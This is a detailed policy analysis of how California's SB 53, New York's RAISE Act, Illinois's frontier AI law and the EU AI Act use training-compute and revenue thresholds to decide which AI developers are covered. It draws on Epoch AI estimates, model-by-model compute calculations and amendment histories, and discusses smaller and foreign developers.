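In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on AI policy. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. The report compares four things a threshold could measure: a property of the developer, such as its headcount; the resources used to build the model, including training compute; the model's test results; and the model's impact, such as how many people use it.

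Developers can estimate compute before training, whereas test results come after development and user numbers come after release. A rule on handling training data would be of little use if developers learned only after release that it applied to them.

Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a data centre operator may be able to confirm how much a customer used. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper written before SB 53, adds that compute tracks performance more closely than parameter count or dataset size does, and is hard to manipulate.

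Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless list five weaknesses of compute thresholds. Like other critics, they note that algorithms are becoming more efficient, that computing is shifting from training to use, and that techniques such as distillation make it hard to decide what to count. They add that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not measure how a model is distributed or how widely people use it, though both affect the risk.

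Training compute varies widely between kinds of model. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, reported using less than 10^23 FLOP, under a two-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order allowed for this variation in one case, setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The state laws have no equivalent because they cover only general-purpose models.

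Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and either proxy can fail. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If a company can avoid some duties by staying under 10^26 FLOP, compute may become a worse guide to what its models can do.

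For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone. They think it may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find developers who deserve a closer look. The EU's law is close to this design, because the Commission can cover models below the threshold and exempt models above it. Under the state laws, a developer whose models all fall below the threshold never gets a closer look.

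### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate multiplies parameters by training tokens (the word fragments introduced earlier) and then by six. It needs an adjustment for many recent models, which are built as a "mixture of experts". Such a model divides most of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters that process a given token, called active parameters, belong in the formula:

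FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Counting only a model's active parameters can lower the estimate of its training compute by a factor of about thirty. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model by the Chinese company Moonshot with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of the state threshold, but counting only the active ones gives 3.0 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU threshold.

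DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a 2026 model, is much closer to the EU threshold. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. With 49 billion active parameters, a model needs about 34 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 340 trillion to reach the state threshold of 10^26. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, which draws on DeepSeek's documentation, lists more than 32 trillion. Training therefore took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP or slightly more, which is roughly 6% below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the state threshold.

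Two larger Chinese models followed in the summer of 2026. The news site Forkast reports 104 billion active parameters for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 95 billion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The table shows how much training data each model would need to reach the thresholds.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP | Tokens needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 521 trillion |
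| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Qwen3.8 (2026) | 95 billion | 17.5 trillion | 175 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

If Moonshot trained K3 on 32 trillion tokens, as much as DeepSeek reports for V4, the total would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twice the EU threshold, but Moonshot would have needed five times as much data to reach the US state threshold of 10^26. So K3 and Qwen3.8 probably exceed the EU threshold but not the state one, though the token counts in this calculation are assumptions.

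The formula covers only the initial training run, whereas SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model by training its V3 model further, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that this raised the total from 3.4 × 10^24 to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, an increase of about 18%. If later training added the same proportion to V4-Pro, its total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. Developers may now use a larger share of their training compute for reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did in January 2025.

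A developer can also continue pretraining a finished model. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, which roughly doubled its total training compute to 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate based only on the second run would miss about half of that compute.

None of these additions would bring V4-Pro close to the state laws' threshold, which is more than ten times its estimated compute. Whether it crosses the EU's threshold depends on details that only DeepSeek knows.

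### Which models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI has made the most systematic search for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Its researchers checked releases from companies with enough hardware for large training runs, the top scorers on common benchmarks, and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers post open models. By mid-2025 they had found 33 models that they estimated to be above the threshold. They thought another 22 were probably below it but could not rule them out.

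When a developer had published enough detail, the researchers calculated the compute from the model's size and data or from its hardware and training time. For other language models, they estimated compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known. When they tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. An estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 made this way could therefore be for a model on either side of the EU threshold.

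The 33 models come from a wider range of companies than the American laboratories the debate focuses on. They include models from Mistral in France, from ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, and from the Saudi oil company Aramco, whose model was trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The best-known omission is DeepSeek. Epoch estimates that V3 and R1, the DeepSeek models that alarmed American policymakers in early 2025, were each trained with less than half the compute set by the EU threshold.

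Far fewer models have estimates above 10^26. The first in Epoch's dataset was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP on one page and 4.6 × 10^26 on another. Even the lower figure would have to be too high by a factor of more than 3.5 for Grok 3 to fall below the state threshold. Epoch estimates 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released that July, but labels the figure speculative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also be above the threshold. Epoch's central estimate is 1.5 × 10^26, but its likely range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

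Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is also speculative, but if it is right, GPT-5 is probably below the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer under SB 53 because of another model, but the act requires transparency reports only for models above the threshold. A company can therefore have all the duties of a large frontier developer without having to publish a transparency report on one of its best models.

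Many newer models have no public compute estimate. Epoch AI lists the compute of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as unknown. In a September 2026 summary of its findings, it still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after the model's release, and stressed the word "known". It also reported that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run had kept to that pace, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Developers have more likely stopped disclosing compute than stopped building bigger models, so several models with undisclosed compute may well be above 10^26 FLOP.

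### How many models will exceed them

The number of covered models should rise quickly as computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. The projection that Maldonado cites comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch's researchers projected the largest training run in each year from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed 10^26 FLOP. They ran the calculation for three scenarios.

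| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, three to nine times the 33 that Epoch had found by mid-2025.

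These forecasts are hard to check. Epoch's median forecast was about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but its public estimates include only a few. Either the forecast was too high or some companies have crossed the threshold without publishing the figures. Epoch also counts only notable models and treats V3 and R1 as one, because R1 did not need a new full training run. A regulator might count more, since SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model.

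California's Legislature wanted the act to cover only companies at the frontier, but even in the conservative scenario, 61 models would exceed the threshold, including many that are years behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would exclude those models, but it would also exclude more of the capable models that need little compute.

### How capable the models below the thresholds are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a 24-point gap represents about two and a half years of progress at OpenAI. The table lists nine models in order of training compute.

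| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence in the estimate | Capability score | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Confident | 136.5 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 139.3 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.1 | No | No |
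| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 145.3 | No | No |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 145.3 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 125.8 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 138.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |

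Compute is not a reliable guide to capability, since the scores in the table don't rise consistently with it. DeepSeek-R1 came out a month before Grok 3 and scored about the same with around 1% of the compute. The EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to GPT-4 but not to Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 19 points higher. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, if both estimates are right.

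Some of this difference comes from reasoning. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are reasoning models like OpenAI's o1, so part of their ability comes from the computing they do when answering. But the updated V3 isn't a reasoning model, and it still scored within about two points of Grok 3, with overlapping margins of error.

The comparison is weaker evidence against compute as a measure of capability than it looks, because the models come from different companies and dates. Newer methods need less compute, and xAI may have used its hardware less efficiently than other companies did. Within one company's line of models, more compute has usually meant a better model, as with GPT-4 and GPT-5 or the two Groks. But a single threshold has to sort models from every company and year.

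Defenders of a high threshold can point out that, by Epoch's measure, the United States has produced every model at the frontier since 2023. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, ranging from four to fourteen. Most Chinese models with published estimates are below 10^26 FLOP, so the lag is a rough estimate of how far uncovered models trail the leaders. California decided to wait before regulating developers behind the frontier, but if a dangerous ability appeared in a leading American model, a comparable general model from an uncovered developer might be only months away.

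That inference has limits. The index measures broad ability on published benchmarks, and a model that matches another in mathematics and coding may be worse at helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make a follower look closer to the leaders than it is. The figures run only to December 2025.

The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggest that the gap between Chinese and US models didn't widen much in the first half of 2026. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports that a day after its launch K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's independent index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The independent ranking is better evidence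 because companies choose which results to publish, but it is also an early result.

### What the count can miss

Developers with little computing power can keep up only by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that in one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot says that K3's new design and data made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. If that is true, Moonshot would need 4 × 10^25 FLOP to get results that once took 10^26, and a threshold would have to fall by 60% to catch an equally capable model.

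Distillation creates a different gap, because a compute estimate based on a small distilled model's size and training data leaves out the much larger training run that produced the model it imitates.

Compute used when a model is run may be the hardest kind to include in the count, since it comes after training has finished. A user can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or let it reason for longer. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. The numbers are an illustration rather than experimental results, but they show how a model could have a frontier ability with a hundredth of the training compute in the state laws' threshold. Customers may add the extra compute themselves, so the developer may not know how capable its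 model will become in their hands.

Large developers can also use all these techniques, and with more hardware, which is probably why the most capable models still come from the companies with the most compute. A compute threshold may therefore be reasonably good at identifying who will reach a new ability first, but poor at identifying everyone who has it a year later.

### Who checks the figures

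Regulators get all their compute figures from developers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States under Biden's executive order set up an independent technical way to verify them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but the files don't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. For V4-Pro, the difference between 32 and 34 trillion tokens decides whether the initial training run exceeds the EU threshold, and outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek for the token count.

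A developer that wrongly decides it is below a compute threshold does nothing to comply, so miscounting or concealing compute would affect more than one line in a report. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied, and warn that such a rule can fail because hardly anyone complies.

Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which would help check a developer's compute figure. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use, and has done so with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tried to hide the training. But Ansari points out that billing records don't cover a company's own data centres and that a developer could spread its training over several providers. A tamper-resistant counter in each chip that records its operations would be more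 reliable, but he cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to put into enough chips. For now, outsiders who doubt a developer's figure have to rely mostly on estimates like Epoch's, which can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### How the thresholds can be changed

The EU can apply its heavier duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP without passing a new law. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's parameters, data, benchmark results and reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model. A model like Kimi K2 Thinking could meet the criteria for capability despite its small training run. But the Commission has to make the case for each model separately, and until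 then the provider doesn't have the heavier duties.

The Commission can also amend the threshold. The Act contains no formula for this, so the Commission must judge when to change the number and what to change it to. Ansari cites a proposal by other researchers to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. On Epoch's mid-2025 list, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have numerical estimates above that. The change would spare the developers of many older models, but the Commission would then have to designate most of the capable models individually.

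To include DeepSeek-R1, the EU would have to lower its threshold below 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also cover Alibaba's much weaker Qwen2.5-72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. No single threshold would include the efficient new models and leave out the inefficient old ones.

California came close to adopting more flexible rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces how the definition in SB 1047 changed. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that figure. This second test was meant for models like R1. It would have been hard to apply, because no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP in 2024 to serve as a comparison. If Grok 3 were used instead, there would have been a good case that R1 was covered.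 The final version of the bill replaced the test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, but let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027.

SB 53 lacks the performance test and gives no agency the power to change its compute threshold. It provides only for a yearly review by the Department of Technology, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this review mainly as a safeguard against "scope creep", the risk that cheaper computing will bring too many developers under the act. The evidence on DeepSeek and Moonshot also points to the opposite risk, that the threshold will miss capable models. Raising the threshold on the department's recommendation would make that risk worse.

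A change made by the Legislature has more democratic legitimacy than an agency's rule, and companies have fewer grounds to challenge it in court. But an agency can usually act faster and employ specialists, which matters when trailing developers catch up in months. The three states would also have to act separately. If California lowered its threshold in 2027, a developer below 10^26 FLOP would still have no duties under the New York and Illinois laws until their legislatures amended them too.

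## Developers below the revenue threshold

All three state laws define anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP as a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. However, the states require safety frameworks, risk summaries and registration only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and still be below that threshold.

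### How the test works

California, New York and Illinois define a large frontier developer in almost the same words, as one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is what a company takes in before it subtracts its costs, so a company that loses money can still be large. The statutes don't limit the total to revenue from AI or from customers in the state, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have to count its grocery sales. Investors' money doesn't count, because selling shares raises capital, which isn't revenue.

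The statutes set no percentage at which a shareholder controls a company and so becomes its affiliate. A parent with 80% of the votes clearly has control. A chip maker with a 10% stake and no board seat almost certainly doesn't, so its revenue doesn't count toward the threshold. Lawyers could argue either way about a cloud company that owned 35% of a laboratory and supplied all its computing.

The affiliate rule can make a laboratory a large frontier developer even if it sells very little. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which has billions of dollars in yearly revenue, acquired xAI in February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 with more than 10^26 FLOP each, so xAI would be a large frontier developer even if Grok earned no revenue. xAI had probably passed the revenue threshold before the acquisition, since it merged with the social network X in 2025.

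Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing laboratory takes on the heavier duties only in the year after its revenue passes the threshold. The table shows this for a hypothetical laboratory with no affiliates.

| Year | What the laboratory does | Revenue that year | Revenue the test uses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Trains a model above 10^26 FLOP | $20 million | None (2025) | Frontier developer |
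| 2027 | Sells the model widely | $600 million | $20 million (2026) | Frontier developer |
| 2028 | Continues selling | $900 million | $600 million (2027) | Large frontier developer from 1 January |

This laboratory could keep releasing models throughout 2027 without publishing a framework or a summary of its risk assessments. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill, as the state Senate passed it, gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies as large to hire an auditor, so this laboratory would have until 31 March 2028.

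The lag also applies when revenue falls. If the laboratory's revenue fell to $450 million in 2029, it would leave the upper tier on 1 January 2030, even if its models had become more capable. An acquisition probably involves no lag. If a company that earned $10 billion in 2026 bought the laboratory in June 2027, the laboratory would become large that day under the natural reading of the definition, because its new affiliate's 2026 revenue exceeds the threshold.

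Using last year's figures makes sense because a developer can know early in January which duties it has, whereas a test based on the current year could leave it unsure until December. Legislators could have shortened the wait by using revenue over the latest three or six months, but then who is covered would change more often.

### How the line reached $500 million

SB 53's safety provisions at first had no revenue threshold. The version of 8 July 2025 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a general model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and every duty applied to all large developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

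By 5 September, legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in a second analysis under the same title for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The same changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. They also added the lower tier of frontier developers, which the July bill lacked.

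| Annual revenue of a developer above 10^26 FLOP | Version of 8 July | With the July committee amendment | September version, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| Above $100 million, up to $500 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| Above $500 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The September changes loosened the requirements for some developers and tightened them for others. A developer with $300 million in revenue no longer had to publish a framework or summarize its risk assessments. One with $30 million, which the July amendment would have left out altogether, now had to report incidents and publish basic information about its models.

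New York first defined the developers its law covered by their spending on computing. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) gives the text that the governor signed in December 2025, before the amendment of March 2026. That text applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model had to take more than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers had to value that computing at average American cloud prices, so a company couldn't avoid the law by citing the lower costs of its own data centre.

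Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act did not consider a developer's revenue. A laboratory with no customers that spent $150 million on one frontier training run would have been subject to every duty in the act, including a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that ban for all developers and moved such a laboratory into the lower tier. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the new revenue test as narrowing the class of large frontier developers.

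The amendment also widened the law to cover large training runs that become cheaper as computing prices fall. If a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $60 million in 2028, the original text would not have covered it, but the amended text would, at least for the basic duties. Before New York's governor signed the act, Gluck noted in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, that California's revenue test could cover different companies from New York's spending test.

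New York also dropped its clause on distilled models, which mattered mostly for large companies that sell small, cheap versions of their biggest models. The clause treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and spent more than $5 million on computing. But the developer had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that spent $6 million to distill one powerful model would have been outside the original act too.

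A less noticed amendment deleted the rule that a buyer acquiring full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the large developer and took on its responsibilities. The amended definition, like California's, covers only a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A rich company that bought a model outright from a small, unaffiliated laboratory might therefore not be a frontier developer unless it trained the model further.

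### What smaller frontier developers owe, and who can penalize them

Smaller frontier developers still have the basic duties in all three states, except that New York has no whistleblower protections. The table shows how California divides duties between smaller and larger developers.

| Under SB 53 | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at deployment | Yes | Yes |
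| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Published frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation against covered employees | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty under the act's AI safety chapter | No | Yes |

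The act requires a smaller developer to publish its model's languages and intended uses, but not to test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. The act also doesn't require the developer to follow a framework it publishes voluntarily, although lying about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal.

SB 53 requires smaller developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the clause covers a "large frontier developer that fails" to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework.

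New York's penalty clause has the same limit. The Attorney General may seek a penalty "where a large frontier developer fails" to do one of the listed things, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows the same wording in the codified law. The act's daily fine for failing to register doesn't apply to smaller developers either, because only large frontier developers have to register. The state's new AI office may write rules, but the act doesn't extend the Attorney General's penalty to smaller developers that break them.

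Illinois probably also penalizes only large developers. Its maximum penalties match New York's, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three states' legislation "substantially harmonized", but neither fact establishes who can be fined. If only large developers can be penalized in Illinois, a smaller one could fail to file a required incident report in any of the three states without facing the penalty set for that failure.

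Other California laws might reach a developer below the revenue threshold. The state's general unfair competition law lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful business practices, and SB 53's duties are expressly in addition to those in other laws. A court might allow the Attorney General to use the unfair competition law against a smaller developer, or it might conclude that the Legislature meant to spare smaller firms because the penalty clause in SB 53 names only large ones.

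The whistleblower rules are firmer because SB 53 puts them in the Labor Code and applies most of them to every frontier developer. Suppose a small laboratory fires a safety researcher after she tells the Attorney General that it concealed an incident. She can sue, ask for a temporary order protecting her during the case, and recover her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the firing, the laboratory has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws, by contrast, expressly bar private lawsuits. But her lawsuit would cover only the retaliation, and the laboratory would still face no penalty under the act for concealing the incident.

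Cities can't fill the gap with their own rules either, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, could not require start-ups in the city to publish frameworks.

### Well-funded laboratories with little revenue

The revenue test matters most for laboratories that have raised enough money to train a frontier model but haven't sold much. Three American companies fitted that description when they raised large sums in 2025:

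- Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, reportedly raised $2 billion in April at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product and said that it would not sell one before it had built a safe superintelligent system.
- Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, which came out in October, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models.
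- Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October at a valuation of $8 billion to build open-weight frontier models.

None of them had reported annual revenue anywhere near $500 million at the time. Nvidia, whose revenue is far above the threshold, reportedly invested in all three. Its revenue would count towards theirs only if it controlled them, and a minority investment normally doesn't give an investor control.

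These companies could afford to cross the compute threshold. On chips capable of a million billion operations a second, the computing for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, assuming the chips operate at 40% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour each. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot to that, but $2 billion would pay for the computing in more than ten such runs.

It is unclear whether Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines or Reflection AI has crossed the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's numerical estimates above that level include no model from any of them, but developers disclose too little for this to show that all three have stayed below it. If one of them has, it has no duties under the state laws, whatever its revenue.

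The lower tier may therefore have several members or none. New York's public list, which starts in 2027, won't show which, because it will include only large frontier developers. A smaller developer becomes visible when it publishes a transparency report, which it must do only when it deploys a frontier model.

### The argument over the carve-out

Before SB 53 passed, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argued in Out of Control's *More on SB 53* that the revenue test contradicts the bill's own reasoning. He writes that if the Legislature fears what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do, the developer's revenue should not matter, because the model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He attributes the exemption to coalition-building by Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, and advises companies that rely on it to expect legislators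 to narrow or remove it.

Chilson also objects to the threshold on economic grounds. Companies have a reason to stay just below a size at which their duties increase, as he says French firms do at fifty employees. Large buyers can have smaller, exempt companies do the regulated work for them. Because the test counts all revenue, it could also discourage companies outside the AI industry from building their own models. He cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers.

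The last objection matters little in practice, as Chilson largely accepts. Training a frontier model is expensive and difficult, so nearly all of these companies will license one and customize it. He reads SB 53 as placing no duties on a company that does this. A reader of his post disagreed, because the definition of a frontier model includes the computing power used for both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The definition of a frontier developer favours Chilson's reading, because it refers to the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". But if a court took the other view, a bank that fine-tuned someone else's frontier model could immediately become a large frontier developer.

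The incentive to stay small is probably weak too. A company with $490 million in revenue is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a framework. The incentive would be stronger if the law's duties were costlier, or if the threshold were low enough that compliance took a noticeable share of a company's income.

Chilson himself gives the main reply to his safety objection, which is that making every developer pay for a compliance programme could protect established companies from competition. Exempting smaller firms might encourage new ones to attempt very large training runs, which is a benefit if the alternative is a market with four or five developers. This reply doesn't address the point about risk. Chilson still doesn't want the heavier duties extended to small firms, because he thinks the bill's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size.

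The cost argument holds for a start-up with little money, but it is much weaker for a laboratory with $2 billion in the bank. Such a laboratory can afford a few people to write a framework and summarize its tests, whether or not it has customers. Under SB 53, the yearly review should keep the upper tier for "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where investors fund years of research before the first sale. A test that also counted money raised or, as some proposals do, research spending would better identify well-resourced developers.

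Revenue is useful as a rough measure of how many people use a company's models. A developer that earns little may have few customers, so a fault in its model may affect fewer people. But a free product or an open-weight model can reach millions of users without earning anything. Revenue is also a poor guide to the risk of the harms the state laws address, since one person with a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe.

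### The European Union's approach

The EU's systemic-risk duties don't depend on revenue, so a start-up that places a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP on the EU market has the same duties as Google. For a new model, these duties start at release, whatever the developer's sales.

The Commission can also fine a company that has sold nothing. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so every provider with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million ceiling. A small company's actual fine would probably be much lower. California's penalties happen to begin at a similar level of revenue.

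Europe may therefore provide the best evidence on whether smaller developers can bear the heavier duties. The French company Mistral, which has a model that Epoch estimates was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, signed the Code of Practice in 2025, when its revenue was well below $500 million. Its signature suggests it considered the commitments manageable. The burden of these commitments on a company of that size should become clearer now that the Commission can enforce them.

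## Developers based abroad

A law can cover a foreign developer even if no regulator could enforce it abroad. A developer that wants to keep selling in a market may also follow a law there that nobody could force on it. Coverage, enforceability and compliance are therefore separate questions, and the answers differ most for the Chinese laboratories whose models now compete with the leading American ones. Being foreign doesn't determine the answers by itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic are also foreign developers in the EU and both have signed its Code of Practice.

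### Who the texts cover

SB 53 applies to "a person" who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the full text of the act, does not limit the AI safety chapter to companies based in California or to models available there. Read literally, the chapter would require a laboratory in Hangzhou to publish a transparency report when it released a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, even if nobody in California could use the model. The revenue test has no territorial limit either. Alibaba and Xiaomi each earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so they would have the heavier duties as soon as they crossed the compute threshold.

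New York's territorial limit applies to the model rather than the company. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management research, notes that the act covers even a model "operating" only partly in the state, which could make the limit quite weak. If an American cloud company ran a copy of a Chinese open-weight model in a data centre in Buffalo, the model would be operating in New York even if its developer had never dealt with anyone there.

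*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can access, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". That is too broad for now, because the laws cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that as of 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model had estimated training compute above that threshold. The largest took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Unless a Chinese laboratory has crossed it with an unreleased model, the state laws place no duties on Chinese laboratories, even those with customers in the three states.

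The largest Chinese models would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a year if their training compute grew fivefold annually, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier models. A shortage of chips may slow that growth.

The EU's AI Act already covers foreign providers that place models on the EU market, and its compute threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 are probably above the EU threshold, so both companies would have the Act's heaviest duties.

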